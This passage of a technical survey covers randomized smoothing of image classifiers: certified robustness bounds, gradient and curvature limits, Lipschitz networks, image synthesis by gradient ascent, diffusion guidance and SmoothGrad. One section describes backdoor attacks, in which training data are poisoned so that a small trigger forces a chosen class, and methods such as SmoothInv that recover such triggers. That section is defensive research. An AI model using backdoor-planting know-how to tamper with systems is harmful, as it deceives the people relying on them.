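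Φ⁻¹(f̂_A(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ

and any other class B, whose score started no higher than the runner-up's p_B, satisfies

Φ⁻¹(f̂_B(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ

Class A stays ahead as long as the first right-hand side is larger than the second, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). This bound is the radius R that Cohen and colleagues had derived from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistical testing. The argument above does not require f to be a hard vote, so the radius also holds for soft smoothing.

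The first bound also gives a certificate, but a weaker one. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it certifies a radius of 0.31, or 0.61 with the halved constant, compared with 1.16 from the sharper bound. As the lead approaches its maximum of 1, the radius from the first bound levels off at about 0.63σ, while the radius from the sharper bound grows without limit.

Brau and colleagues point out that this relates smoothing to the Lipschitz networks mentioned earlier. The certified radius of such a network is the lead of the top score divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. For smoothing, the lead is Φ⁻¹(f̂_A) − Φ⁻¹(f̂_B), which shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, so the same division gives R again.

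### How fast the gradient can turn

Smoothing also limits second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes from one image to the next. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that if a loss takes values between 0 and M, the gradient of its smoothed version is Lipschitz with a constant of at most 2M/σ². They needed this result for a training method whose convergence depends on a smooth loss. A ReLU network's loss is not smooth without the averaging.

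For a class score, M is 1, and a calculation like the one above gives a smaller constant. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, every derivative of a smoothed function can be found by differentiating the noise density the same number of times and integrating f against the result. In the direction u, the second derivative is E[(s² − 1) f(x + ε)]/σ². It is largest when f is 1 where |s| > 1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 2φ(1)/σ², or about 0.48/σ². The most negative value has the same magnitude.

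At σ = 0.5, the gradients at two images 0.1 apart therefore differ by at most 0.19. If one of the gradients has the maximum length of 0.80, the angle between them is at most about 14 degrees. If its length is only 0.05, roughly what the bound allows at a score of 99%, the same calculation gives no limit on the angle once the images are 0.03 apart.

A gradient can even reverse over an arbitrarily short distance. Suppose f is 1 in a slab between two parallel planes and 0 outside it. The smoothed score peaks on the midplane, where its gradient is zero. On either side, the gradient points back towards the midplane, so two images on opposite sides have opposite gradients, however close they are. The curvature bound ensures only that both gradients are very short when the images are close together.

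Levine and colleagues found that this slab is the worst case for a certificate that uses the gradient as well as the score. If the gradient has its maximum length, the worst case is a single flat boundary, and the certificate is the same as one that uses only the score. A shorter gradient rules out a single flat boundary, so the certified radius can grow. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, knowing that the gradient is zero increases the certified radius from 0.13 to 0.34. At p_A = 0.99, it grows only from 1.16 to 1.29. Their certificate is tight, so no other certificate based only on the score and gradient can give a larger radius. In practice, error in estimating the gradient reduces these radii.

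The radius in this certificate depends only on the gradient's length. The gradient's direction affects only the shape of the certified region. Mohapatra and colleagues show that this region extends furthest along the gradient and least far against it. This information helped them most with restricted changes, such as those confined to one colour channel, and only slightly with general ℓ2 changes.

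### Why the bound leaves the direction free

The bounds hold for every function with values between 0 and 1. Brau and colleagues note that the function only has to be measurable, a technical condition that any network meets. After smoothing, a network with random weights therefore satisfies the same bounds as a well-trained one. If the bounds alone made gradients look like images, the gradients of a smoothed untrained network would look like images too.

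A half-space makes the point exactly. Take a unit vector v and a threshold b, and let f(x) be 1 if v·x ≥ b and 0 otherwise. Then

f̂(x) = Φ((v·x − b)/σ) and ∇f̂(x) = φ((v·x − b)/σ) v/σ

For a half-space classifier with normal vector v, the gradient has the maximum length at every image and always points along v. The certificates are equally good whether v is a drawing of a terrier, a checkerboard or random noise. Salman and colleagues use such a half-space in their proof as the function that attains the bound.

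A half-space along a pattern of static can be both robust and accurate on an invented dataset, so these two properties together do not guarantee image-like gradients in general. Suppose someone adds the same pattern of static, with an ℓ2 norm of 2.5, to every photograph of one class and subtracts it from every photograph of the other. In a 224 by 224 colour photograph, this shifts a typical pixel value by less than 2 of its 255 levels, which is hard to see. Photographs differ by only a few tenths along a random direction of static, so the half-space along this pattern separates the classes almost perfectly. At σ = 0.5, its smoothed scores are close to 100% and its certified radii are around 2.5, but its gradient is still static.

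This weakens the argument of Tsipras and colleagues that a classifier insensitive to tiny changes must have a gradient that points towards visible ones. Whether a change of a given norm is visible depends on how it is spread out. The minimum change of 2.33 needed to go from 1% to 99% could move five pixel values across their whole range, or 400 of them by about 30 levels each. Spread evenly, it would shift each value by about 1.5 levels in an ImageNet photograph and about 11 in a CIFAR-10 image. The certificate allows all of these changes. If the gradients of real smoothed classifiers show shapes and textures more than faint static, that has to come from the photographs and from what the base network learned from them.

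The bound also loses much of its relevance because Kaur and colleagues make the images with projected steepest descent. Every step has a fixed length, so a gradient of 0.05 moves the image as far as one of 0.80. A network can also meet the bound without its gradients looking any less noisy. Standard networks without attention layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, though often a huge one, so dividing a vanilla network's logits by a large enough number brings their gradients under any chosen ceiling and leaves them looking exactly as noisy.

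The bounds also don't cover the expected logit, which Kaur and colleagues used as the objective for most of their images, because it has no fixed range. For example, adding the same function K v·x to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the certificates, but it adds K v to the gradient of every expected logit. If K is large and v is a pattern of static, the gradient steps would add static to the image.

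Smoothing still limits the gradient of the expected logit, but the limit is higher for networks whose logits vary more under noise. By the Stein formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's norm is at most τ/σ, where τ is the standard deviation of the logit across noisy copies of the image. For example, if τ = 3 and σ = 0.5, the norm is at most 6.

### What the guarantee contributes

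The bound rules out the tiny changes that spoil image synthesis with an ordinary network. In the example from Brau and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of 0.07 erased the predicted class's lead in an ordinary network. With a smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5, raising a class from 1% to even 50% takes a change of at least 1.16. An attack on the smoothed score therefore cannot succeed with a tiny change, and has to keep moving in directions that raise the score under noise.

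The curvature bound helps in a similar way. When the gradient turns slowly relative to the length of a step, successive steps push in similar directions and their effects add up, whereas they can cancel if it changes abruptly. The same applies to the expected logit, whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 τ/σ², where τ is the largest standard deviation along the path. Both properties make it easier for hundreds of steps to build a picture, provided the individual gradients contain one.

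Averaging also makes gradients depend less on the particular network. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their gradients at the same test image. The plain gradients differed markedly, and averaging made them much more alike. Their upper bound on how much replacing one training image can change the averaged gradient falls as σ grows. But the averaged gradient can also differ more from the plain one, and the upper bound on that difference grows in proportion to σ.

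Whatever two independently trained networks share plausibly comes from the data, so this result fits the idea that averaging brings out features of the class. The evidence is indirect, though, because Ye and Farnia's bound is on the ℓ2 distance between gradients, which also shrinks if averaging only makes them shorter. Two networks can also agree on a gradient that no person would recognise.

### Networks with a built-in limit

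If limiting the gradient's length were enough to make it image-like, networks with that limit built into their architecture should have image-like gradients without averaging. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) connects such networks to smoothing. If an output of the base network has Lipschitz constant L, its variance across noisy copies is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, the variance is at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.25 for an arbitrary output between 0 and 1. Estimating the smoothed score to the same accuracy then takes fewer copies. Delattre and colleagues describe noise training as another way to lower the base network's Lipschitz constant, with less loss of performance than a strict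 constraint.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) reported aligned gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They trained these networks on clothing images, faces, cats and dogs, and ImageNet. Following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5 and changed whether a face had its mouth open. On ImageNet, the individual gradients were harder to interpret, but images made by gradient ascent for a class, such as goldfish or butterfly, were much clearer than those from an ordinary network. The 1-Lipschitz network was 67% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75% for the ordinary one.

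They also measured how well the gradients matched the image regions that people mark as important for recognising an object. Their ImageNet networks outperformed more than 100 others, including one trained specifically to match human attention. In another test, they checked whether replacing pixels with noise lowered the score more where the gradients were larger. The correlation on ImageNet was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the ordinary one.

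The training loss played a large part, at least in theory. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the network's output f(x) is a single number whose sign gives the class, and training minimises

(mean of f over class −1) − (mean of f over class +1) + λ · mean of max(0, m − y f(x))

The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes as far apart as the 1-Lipschitz constraint allows. The last term penalises images that are misclassified or classified with a margin below m, and λ sets its weight. This loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. The solution to this problem pairs each image x of one class with an image z of the other.

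For the best possible f, the outputs at x and z differ by exactly the distance between the two images. Since f can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must change at this maximum rate along the whole straight line from x to z. The gradient at x therefore has length 1 and lies along that line, and following it in the right direction leads to z, a real image of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues prove this for the exact optimum, which a trained network only approximates. They suggest that the gradients are less clear on ImageNet because a transport plan is harder to define among 1,000 classes.

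In this argument, the transport loss sets the gradient's direction by forcing the network to use its full permitted slope between real images. The Lipschitz constraint alone would not set the direction, because the function v·x is 1-Lipschitz for any unit vector v, including one made of static. The experiments do not separate the effects of the loss and the constraint, because the ordinary networks had neither. Those networks were trained with cross-entropy and also used different activation and normalisation layers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes 1-Lipschitz networks as naturally aligned without any data on where people look, but those networks were also trained with the transport loss.

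A better comparison would keep the constraint and replace the transport loss with another loss that rewards large margins, such as cross-entropy with an offset subtracted from the correct class's score. Removing the transport loss without replacing it would also be unfair because, as Brau and colleagues explain, a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins gets certificates close to zero. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier study by Fel and colleagues. According to Serrurier and colleagues, it found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks trained without the transport loss. The study used only its own measures of how consistent explanations are and how well they generalise, so it supports a link between the constraint and steadier gradients but doesn't show whether those gradients also look like the class.

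## Making images by following a smoothed classifier's gradient

The smoothing bound allows a gradient made entirely of static, so it takes an experiment to see what a real smoothed classifier's gradients look like. Kaur and colleagues ran one on ImageNet. They followed the design that Santurkar and colleagues had used to make images with adversarially trained networks, but used a smoothed classifier instead. Its base network was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, which Cohen and colleagues had trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5).

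### One step of the procedure

The procedure looks for the image with the highest expected logit for a target class t among all images within an ℓ2 distance of 40 of a starting image x₀. It takes 300 steps from x₀, and each step changes the current image x as follows:

1. Average the gradients of the target's logit at 20 noisy copies of x, with σ = 0.5, into one gradient g.
2. Move the image a distance of 0.7 along g: x ← x + 0.7 g/‖g‖.
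3. If x is now more than 40 away from x₀, pull it straight back to the surface of the ball: x ← x₀ + 40 (x − x₀)/‖x − x₀‖.

A whole run needs 6,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes. A single step is too small to see. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 photograph, it changes each value by less than half a level out of 255. The 300 steps add up to a path of length 210, more than five times the ball's radius. If successive steps point in mostly the same direction, the image reaches the surface of the ball after about 60 steps, then moves along it for the rest of the run.

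A total change of 40 averages about 0.10 per colour value, or 26 levels, which is plainly visible. The smallest change that could raise a score from 1% to 99% at σ = 0.5 is only 2.33, so the search can keep adding features long after the classifier predicts the target class. The expected logit, which the search maximizes, has no upper limit, so adding features can keep increasing it.

The noise in each copy is even larger, with a length of about 194. The base network can still detect the change the procedure makes, because the noise is spread over all 150,528 dimensions and has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one direction. A finished change of length 40 is 80 times that standard deviation.

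### Turning a photograph into another class

For the first task, Kaur and colleagues chose photographs and target classes at random and steered each photograph towards several targets. They compared the smoothed classifier with a standard network and an adversarially trained one, all at a radius of 40. The standard network produced grainy versions of the original photographs, while both robust classifiers added coherent features of the target class.

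The vanilla network failed even though it had the same radius as the others and took longer steps, of 2.8 instead of 0.7. Its gradient led to changes that raised the target's logit but didn't look like anything recognizable.

This result counts against the conjecture of Tsipras and colleagues that the min-max structure of adversarial training produces image-like gradients, because the base network was trained with random noise and no adversarial examples. It is consistent with their other explanation, that robustness itself is the cause, but also with explanations based on some other aspect of noise training or averaging.

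Kaur and colleagues tested only the combined result of many gradient steps. They did not display the gradient at individual images, so we can't tell from their pictures whether a single gradient of a smoothed classifier would be recognisable.

### Generating an image from a seed

The second task starts from a blurry seed drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the class, like those Santurkar and colleagues used. The same 300 steps then raise the class's expected logit. Kaur and colleagues show pairs of images for a range of ImageNet classes and judge them visually similar to real examples, but often lacking global coherence. For example, their picture of a solar dish contains several overlapping dishes.

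The objective can explain the extra dishes. To tell solar dishes from 999 other classes, a network has to detect the parts and textures of a dish, but it does not need to count them or check that they form one object. A second dish can therefore raise the logit further, and the procedure does not penalise it. The base network learned from labelled photographs, which did not teach it to reject implausible scenes.

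Some of the likeness in these images may also come from the seed, which already has the typical colours and layout of the class. The result stays within a distance of 40 from the seed, so a convincing background need not come from the gradient. The photograph task is a cleaner test because its starting image belongs to another class, so any feature of the target class has to come from the gradient.

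### What affects the quality of the images

Kaur and colleagues varied the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the objective and how they trained the base network. The noise level made the most obvious difference. At σ = 0.25, the procedure tended to scatter features of the target across the picture, while at σ = 1.00 it tended to produce a single coherent object.

The noise probably shifts the classifier towards large features. A small patch of fur disappears under heavy noise, but the outline of a whole dog covers enough pixels to remain visible, so a classifier that works at σ = 1.00 has to rely more on the outline. Its gradient would then emphasise whole objects. The images improved as σ rose, even though the classifier's accuracy fell. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base network for each noise level, so raising σ changed both the training and the averaging. The comparison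 therefore can't show which of the two matters.

The number of noisy copies mattered much less. Images made with only one copy per step lost just some of their detail. For example, one terrier had fewer ears than the terriers made with more copies. One copy may be enough because a 300-step run still uses 300 noise vectors if the noise is new at each step, so some of the averaging happens across steps.

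Kaur and colleagues do not explain why the expected logit gave better images than the cross-entropy loss. One possible cause is how much weight each noisy copy receives. If p is the target's probability on a copy, the gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Late in a run, the network is nearly certain on most copies, so the few undecided ones determine the direction of a cross-entropy step. This makes the estimate much noisier than the expected logit's, which weights all 20 copies equally.

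Santurkar and colleagues obtained good images with cross-entropy, which fits this account, since an adversarially trained network needs only one gradient per step and has no noisy copies to weight. But Kaur and colleagues also used different step lengths in their comparison, 2.0 for cross-entropy and 0.7 for the expected logit, which may explain some of the difference.

The last comparison replaced noise training with SmoothAdv training, in which the base network learns from adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Kaur and colleagues saw no large difference in image quality at σ = 0.5 or σ = 1.0, even though SmoothAdv had raised certified accuracy considerably. This is only weak evidence against a simple rule that more robust classifiers make better images, because viewers could easily miss a moderate improvement. Kaur and colleagues kept the noise-trained network for their main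 results to show that the effect does not depend on any adversarial training.

### What the design leaves open

The study is a short workshop paper whose evidence consists of pictures. The random choice of photographs and targets guards against showing only the successes, but no independent raters judged the images, and there is no numerical score comparing them with those of the adversarially trained network. All the results come from one architecture and one data set.

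The most important gap is that Kaur and colleagues ran no control in which they followed a vanilla network's gradients averaged over noise. Their smoothed classifier differed from the vanilla network in two ways. Its base network had trained on noise, and the procedure averaged its gradients over noisy copies. The σ = 0 column in their comparison of noise levels shows the vanilla network without averaging. Their images therefore show that the combination works, but not how much each part contributes. The images made with a single noisy copy come closest to separating the two effects.

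### The same procedure with adversarially trained networks

The corresponding experiment by Santurkar and colleagues used the same architecture and the same radius, but far less computation:

| | Kaur and colleagues | Santurkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | adversarial examples, ℓ2 norm up to 3 |
| Objective | expected logit | cross-entropy |
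| Steps | 300 of length 0.7 | 60 of length 1 |
| Gradients per step | 20 | 1 |
| Forward and backward passes per image | 6,000 of each | 60 of each |

The smoothed classifier needed a hundred times as many passes for each image. Adversarial training moves much of the computation to the training stage, where each weight update here required a seven-step attack.

Santurkar and colleagues shrank the training images by a factor of four in each direction to make their seeds. A Gaussian for full-size images would need a covariance matrix with more than 22 billion entries, compared with about 89 million for images of 56 by 56 pixels. They then enlarged each seed to full size by repeating its pixels. The steps are not random with an adversarially trained network, so all the variety among images of one class comes from the seeds. Santurkar and colleagues thought a richer distribution, such as a mixture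 of several Gaussians per class, would give better samples.

The method's quality scores are now mainly of historical interest. On ImageNet, its Inception Score, computed from 50,000 images, was higher than BigGAN's but well below the 332 scored by real training images. The comparison with BigGAN was slightly uneven because BigGAN's images were 256 by 256 pixels and the method's were 224 by 224. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 7.5, below the older generator WGAN-GP (8.4), BigGAN (9.2) and real images (11.2).

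This contrast supports Santurkar and colleagues' suspicion that the ImageNet score was inflated. The network that computes the score was trained on ImageNet, so an adversarial image made for an ImageNet class can fool it into predicting that same class. CIFAR-10's classes don't match the network's, so adversarial images would raise the score less. They also argue that harder classification tasks make a network learn finer features, which would give ImageNet a legitimate advantage. But their ImageNet images had a far worse Fréchet Inception Distance than BigGAN's, which suggests that finer features are not the whole explanation.

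Other results from the same study show that the images depict what the classifier relies on, even when that is not the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained one network to tell horses from zebras while resisting changes that shifted no pixel by more than a set amount. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the translation failed, apparently because the network had learned to associate horses with blue sky. When they sharpened small images, the results scored only slightly higher than ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of pixel accuracy (21.53 decibels against 21.30), but looked much sharper in regions relevant to the class.

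Kaur and colleagues published neither kind of quality score for their images. They showed pictures from the smoothed and the adversarially trained classifier side by side without ranking them, and both classifiers produced recognisable pictures.

### Finding hidden triggers with smoothed classifiers

Later researchers applied the method to backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a network's training data so that the network assigns any image containing a small pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. The network otherwise behaves normally. If gradient steps can add to an image the features a classifier has learned for a class, they should be able to add the trigger too.

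*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) applied this method to classifiers that had not been trained on noise. To make smoothing work, they put a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. They took 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the image at each step. They set the noise level to σ = 1.00 because Kaur and colleagues had found that more noise gave better images.

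They compared three ways of using a poisoned classifier, whose only classes were panda and aeroplane, to alter a photograph of a panda. Following the classifier's own gradient left vague traces of the trigger. Averaging over noise without the denoiser produced no obvious pattern. Adding the denoiser produced distinct patches in the trigger's colours. In this case, averaging alone was not enough, and the classifier also had to work on noisy images.

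In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) again used classifiers trained without noise, with and without a denoiser, but this time the version without one also recovered the backdoor triggers. Their method, SmoothInv, starts from one clean photograph and takes 400 steps towards a suspected target class, with cross-entropy as the objective. It uses 40 noisy copies per step, though ten were enough in most cases.

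One of Sun and Kolter's ImageNet networks had a nine-pixel trigger in the top left corner. The gradient steps produced a similar high-contrast pattern in that corner, although the procedure was not given the trigger's location. When Sun and Kolter added the recovered patterns to other photographs, the network assigned 99.5% of them to the attacker's class, compared with 92% for patterns found with a denoiser and 84% for patterns found without smoothing. These figures are somewhat biased towards smoothing, because Sun and Kolter kept the most successful of eight settings for each starting image.

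Without a denoiser, noise at σ = 0.25 cut the same network's accuracy on photographs from 69% to 2.8%, but the trigger's success rate barely fell and was still 95%. Sun and Kolter had guessed that a smoothed classifier needs only to recognise a feature under noise to reveal it, even if it recognises little else. This may also explain why SmoothInv's results disagree with the earlier study's. The earlier study used σ = 1.00 throughout, while SmoothInv could pick the best of four noise levels for each image.

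By this reasoning, averaging a vanilla network's gradients should reveal few ordinary class features at a noise level where the network no longer recognises the classes. This is an inference from triggers, which are small, artificial and deliberately easy to detect. Sun and Kolter also found that larger noise levels tended to give better pictures for the two ImageNet networks with tiny triggers. They kept the networks fixed while varying σ, so this improvement came from the averaging.

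With the denoiser and ten copies per step, one image took about 340 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the unsmoothed network. But the denoiser gave better-looking results for two other networks with larger triggers. Without it, the patterns spread more into the background of one network's images and included vague artefacts in the other's.

### Guiding diffusion models

Most generators that use a classifier's gradient now combine it with a second model that knows what images look like. A diffusion model starts from pure Gaussian noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image remains. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, steers these steps towards a class y. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, Bayes' rule splits the required direction at a noisy image x_t into two parts:

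∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model supplies the first part, which points towards more plausible images. The second is the input gradient of a classifier, usually multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the guidance. Combining the two addresses the weakness behind the overlapping solar dishes, since the classifier's gradient no longer has to make the whole picture coherent.

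The classifier has to work on images from every stage of the process, so its developers train it on images at all the corresponding noise levels. It closely resembles the base network that Kaur and colleagues used, but standard guidance does not smooth it. Each step uses the gradient at one noisy image instead of an average over many noisy copies.

Clean-trained classifiers do badly in this role. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks to recognise a single attribute in photographs of faces, one on clean images and the other on noisy ones. The clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance before the noise reached level 100 of 400, and its gradients changed abruptly from one level to the next. They got better results by giving the classifier the diffusion model's estimate of the finished image and keeping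 a running average of the gradients over successive steps. The running average resembles smoothing, except that it combines gradients from different steps.

In this literature, "robust" can mean two things. Vaeth and colleagues use it for classifiers trained on the diffusion model's noise. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, call such classifiers "vanilla" and reserve "robust" for adversarially trained ones. They cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that noise makes gradients easier to interpret, but consider the effect weaker than that of adversarial training.

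To test whether the difference matters, Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier on images with both kinds of disturbance. They added the diffusion noise to each training image, then attacked the result within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, stopping as soon as the network made a mistake. They generated 50,000 ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels with each kind of guidance. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, and lower is better.

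| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Classifier trained on noise and attacks | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

The noise-trained classifier accounts for almost all of the improvement in FID. Adversarial training improves it slightly more but somewhat reduces variety. Guidance may partly act as an attack on the network that computes scores like FID, a risk already familiar from the work of Santurkar and colleagues. Kawar and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare pairs of images made from the same random start. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier and 32.4% the noise-trained one, with the rest undecided.

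The gap was easier to see in the gradients themselves. The adversarially trained classifier's gradients showed the object more clearly and contained less static. When Kawar and colleagues used each classifier without a diffusion model to turn an image into another class, the adversarially trained one again gave cleaner results. However, they used the noise-trained network's plain gradient, without the averaging that Kaur and colleagues used, so a smoothed classifier could probably do better than this comparison suggests.

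### The shift to adversarial training

Recent work that needs a classifier whose gradient changes an image in meaningful ways mostly uses adversarial training, often combined with noise. One example is the visual counterfactual explanation, a small but realistic change to an image that would alter the classifier's answer. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes the familiar obstacle that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce only imperceptible noise. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier methods either worked only for adversarially robust models or handled only a few classes. Its own method uses a diffusion model to explain arbitrary ImageNet classifiers, but it still needs a second, adversarially robust classifier to keep the guidance from producing meaningless changes.

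In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use such a classifier to correct the output of flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves images from noise to data along learned paths. The classifier learns to distinguish images on the generator's path from images on a path that ends in real data, and its gradient moves the generator's images towards the second path. On CIFAR-10, a single correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57. Without adversarial training the gradients were unstable, and further corrections helped inconsistently. A model that estimated the density score instead reached a slightly better FID of 3.45 with half the computation per correction, so they used only that version on ImageNet.

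Other researchers have returned to the idea of a classifier that generates images by itself. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, train one network both to classify robustly and to model the distribution of images, using adversarial training instead of an older, unstable sampling method. The published version, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, reports that the network generates 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images and surpasses several strong diffusion models, including one with classifier guidance. *Your Classifier Can Do More* also uses adversarial training to build a combined classifier and generator.

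A classifier-like network can produce recognisable pictures without robust training. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) makes them with CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, by optimising the image at many resolutions at once, with no further training. *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* also leaves CLIP unchanged and builds the image from coarse structure to fine detail, though it uses an adversarially robust starting point. These results change how one should interpret the grainy pictures that Kaur and colleagues obtained from the vanilla network. Its gradient may have contained features of the target class, hidden by noise that a more restricted search would have kept out.

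## Averaging over noise and training on noise: what each contributes

Kaur and colleagues' pictures don't show whether averaging over noise or training on noise makes the gradient image-like. Researchers can study averaging by itself because it works on any trained network. They were already using it in 2017, under the name SmoothGrad, to get clearer explanations of a classifier's decisions. To study noise training by itself, they can look at the gradient of a noise-trained network without averaging.

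### SmoothGrad

The input gradient of a class score can show which pixels matter to a decision, but for ordinary networks it is full of speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient changes sharply over tiny distances, and tested this by moving a photograph a short way in a random direction, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The photograph looked the same throughout and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. The gradient at one point is therefore a poor guide to the gradient nearby, and a local average should be more informative.

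SmoothGrad averages the gradient of one class's score over noisy copies of the input. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting map estimates the gradient of a smoothed network. This result depends on keeping the gradients' signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a common variant, which averages the absolute values of the gradients, does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's derivative is +1 on half of the copies and −1 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. Taking the absolute value after averaging changes only how the map is displayed.

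Smilkov and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and on a small network for MNIST handwritten digits. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range (a σ of 0.1 to 0.2 with pixels scaled to [0,1]) worked best for Inception, though the ideal level varied by image. Averaging more copies made the maps smoother, but they changed little beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than the plain gradients, and the improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. Smilkov and colleagues judged all of this by eye because they knew of no accepted way to score such maps.

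Averaging alone can make the gradient of an ordinary network clearer. Smilkov and colleagues showed this only for single gradients, which they did not follow step by step to make pictures. Their noise was also at most two-fifths of that in Kaur and colleagues' main experiments, where σ was 0.5.

### Noise in training, at test time, or both

Smilkov and colleagues then added noise to the training images as well. For both networks, they compared maps made with noise in training only, at test time only, at both stages and at neither. Training with noise made the maps cleaner even without averaging. Combining the two gave the most coherent maps, and their effects seemed additive.

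The claim that the two effects add up is an impression, because the size of neither effect was measured. Even so, the comparison counts against the simplest explanation of Kaur and colleagues' pictures, that averaging produces the features and noise training only keeps the classifier accurate on noisy copies. If that were right, noise training would leave the plain gradient as speckled as before.

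### What averaging removes

One analysis disputes that SmoothGrad smooths anything. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the averaged gradient as a Taylor series. In one dimension, with g as the plain gradient, the series is

E[g(x + ε)] = g(x) + (σ²/2) g″(x) + (σ⁴/8) g⁗(x) + …

The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric. Seo and colleagues found that the remaining terms are the plain gradient and higher-order derivatives, and that none of them corresponds to smoothing. They concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth".

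The series is correct for smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the higher derivatives do the smoothing. Suppose the gradient is a ripple, g(x) = cos(ωx), where a larger ω means a faster ripple. Differentiating twice multiplies it by −ω², so the series becomes

E[cos(ω(x + ε))] = (1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − …) cos(ωx) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) cos(ωx)

The terms add up to a damping factor that is close to 1 for slow ripples and close to 0 for fast ones. At σ = 0.5, a ripple with ω = 2 keeps 61% of its height, while one with ω = 10 keeps less than a thousandth of a percent.

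The series also fits real networks badly. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The series would therefore make SmoothGrad identical to the plain gradient, but the two produce different maps. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are not smooth and appeal to theorems that networks can approximate smooth functions. But a network can closely match a smooth function's values and still have very different derivatives. Seo and colleagues also could not test the series numerically, because its terms take too much computation. Their analysis does support the more modest claim that the averaged gradient contains information about the network's behaviour some distance from x, and is not just a cleaned-up copy of the gradient at x.

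Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the damping in terms of frequencies. Taking the gradient multiplies each ripple in the network's output by its frequency ω, which exaggerates fast ripples and helps to explain the speckle. Averaging multiplies it by the damping factor. The combined factor is

ω exp(−σ²ω²/2)

This factor is small for very slow and very fast ripples and largest at ω = 1/σ, so it acts as a band-pass filter. The peak is at ω = 10 when σ = 0.1 and at ω = 2 when σ = 0.5.

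Frequency here means how quickly the output rises and falls as pixel values change, not how fine a pattern looks in the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the two tend to go together, so networks often respond at high frequency to fine detail. This offers a reason, though only a statistical one, for averaging to bring out broad shapes.

The choice of σ also partly decides which features appear. For example, a network with two input pixels and the output 0.1 sin(20x₁) + 0.5x₂ has the gradient (2, 0.5) at x = 0, so the first pixel seems four times as important as the second. Averaging the gradient with σ = 0.1 reduces the first entry to 0.27 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the second pixel now seems more important. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that maps made from squared gradients can contradict each other in this way when σ changes. They propose either a fixed rule for choosing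 the noise level or an average over many levels.

### How far averaging gets with an ordinary network

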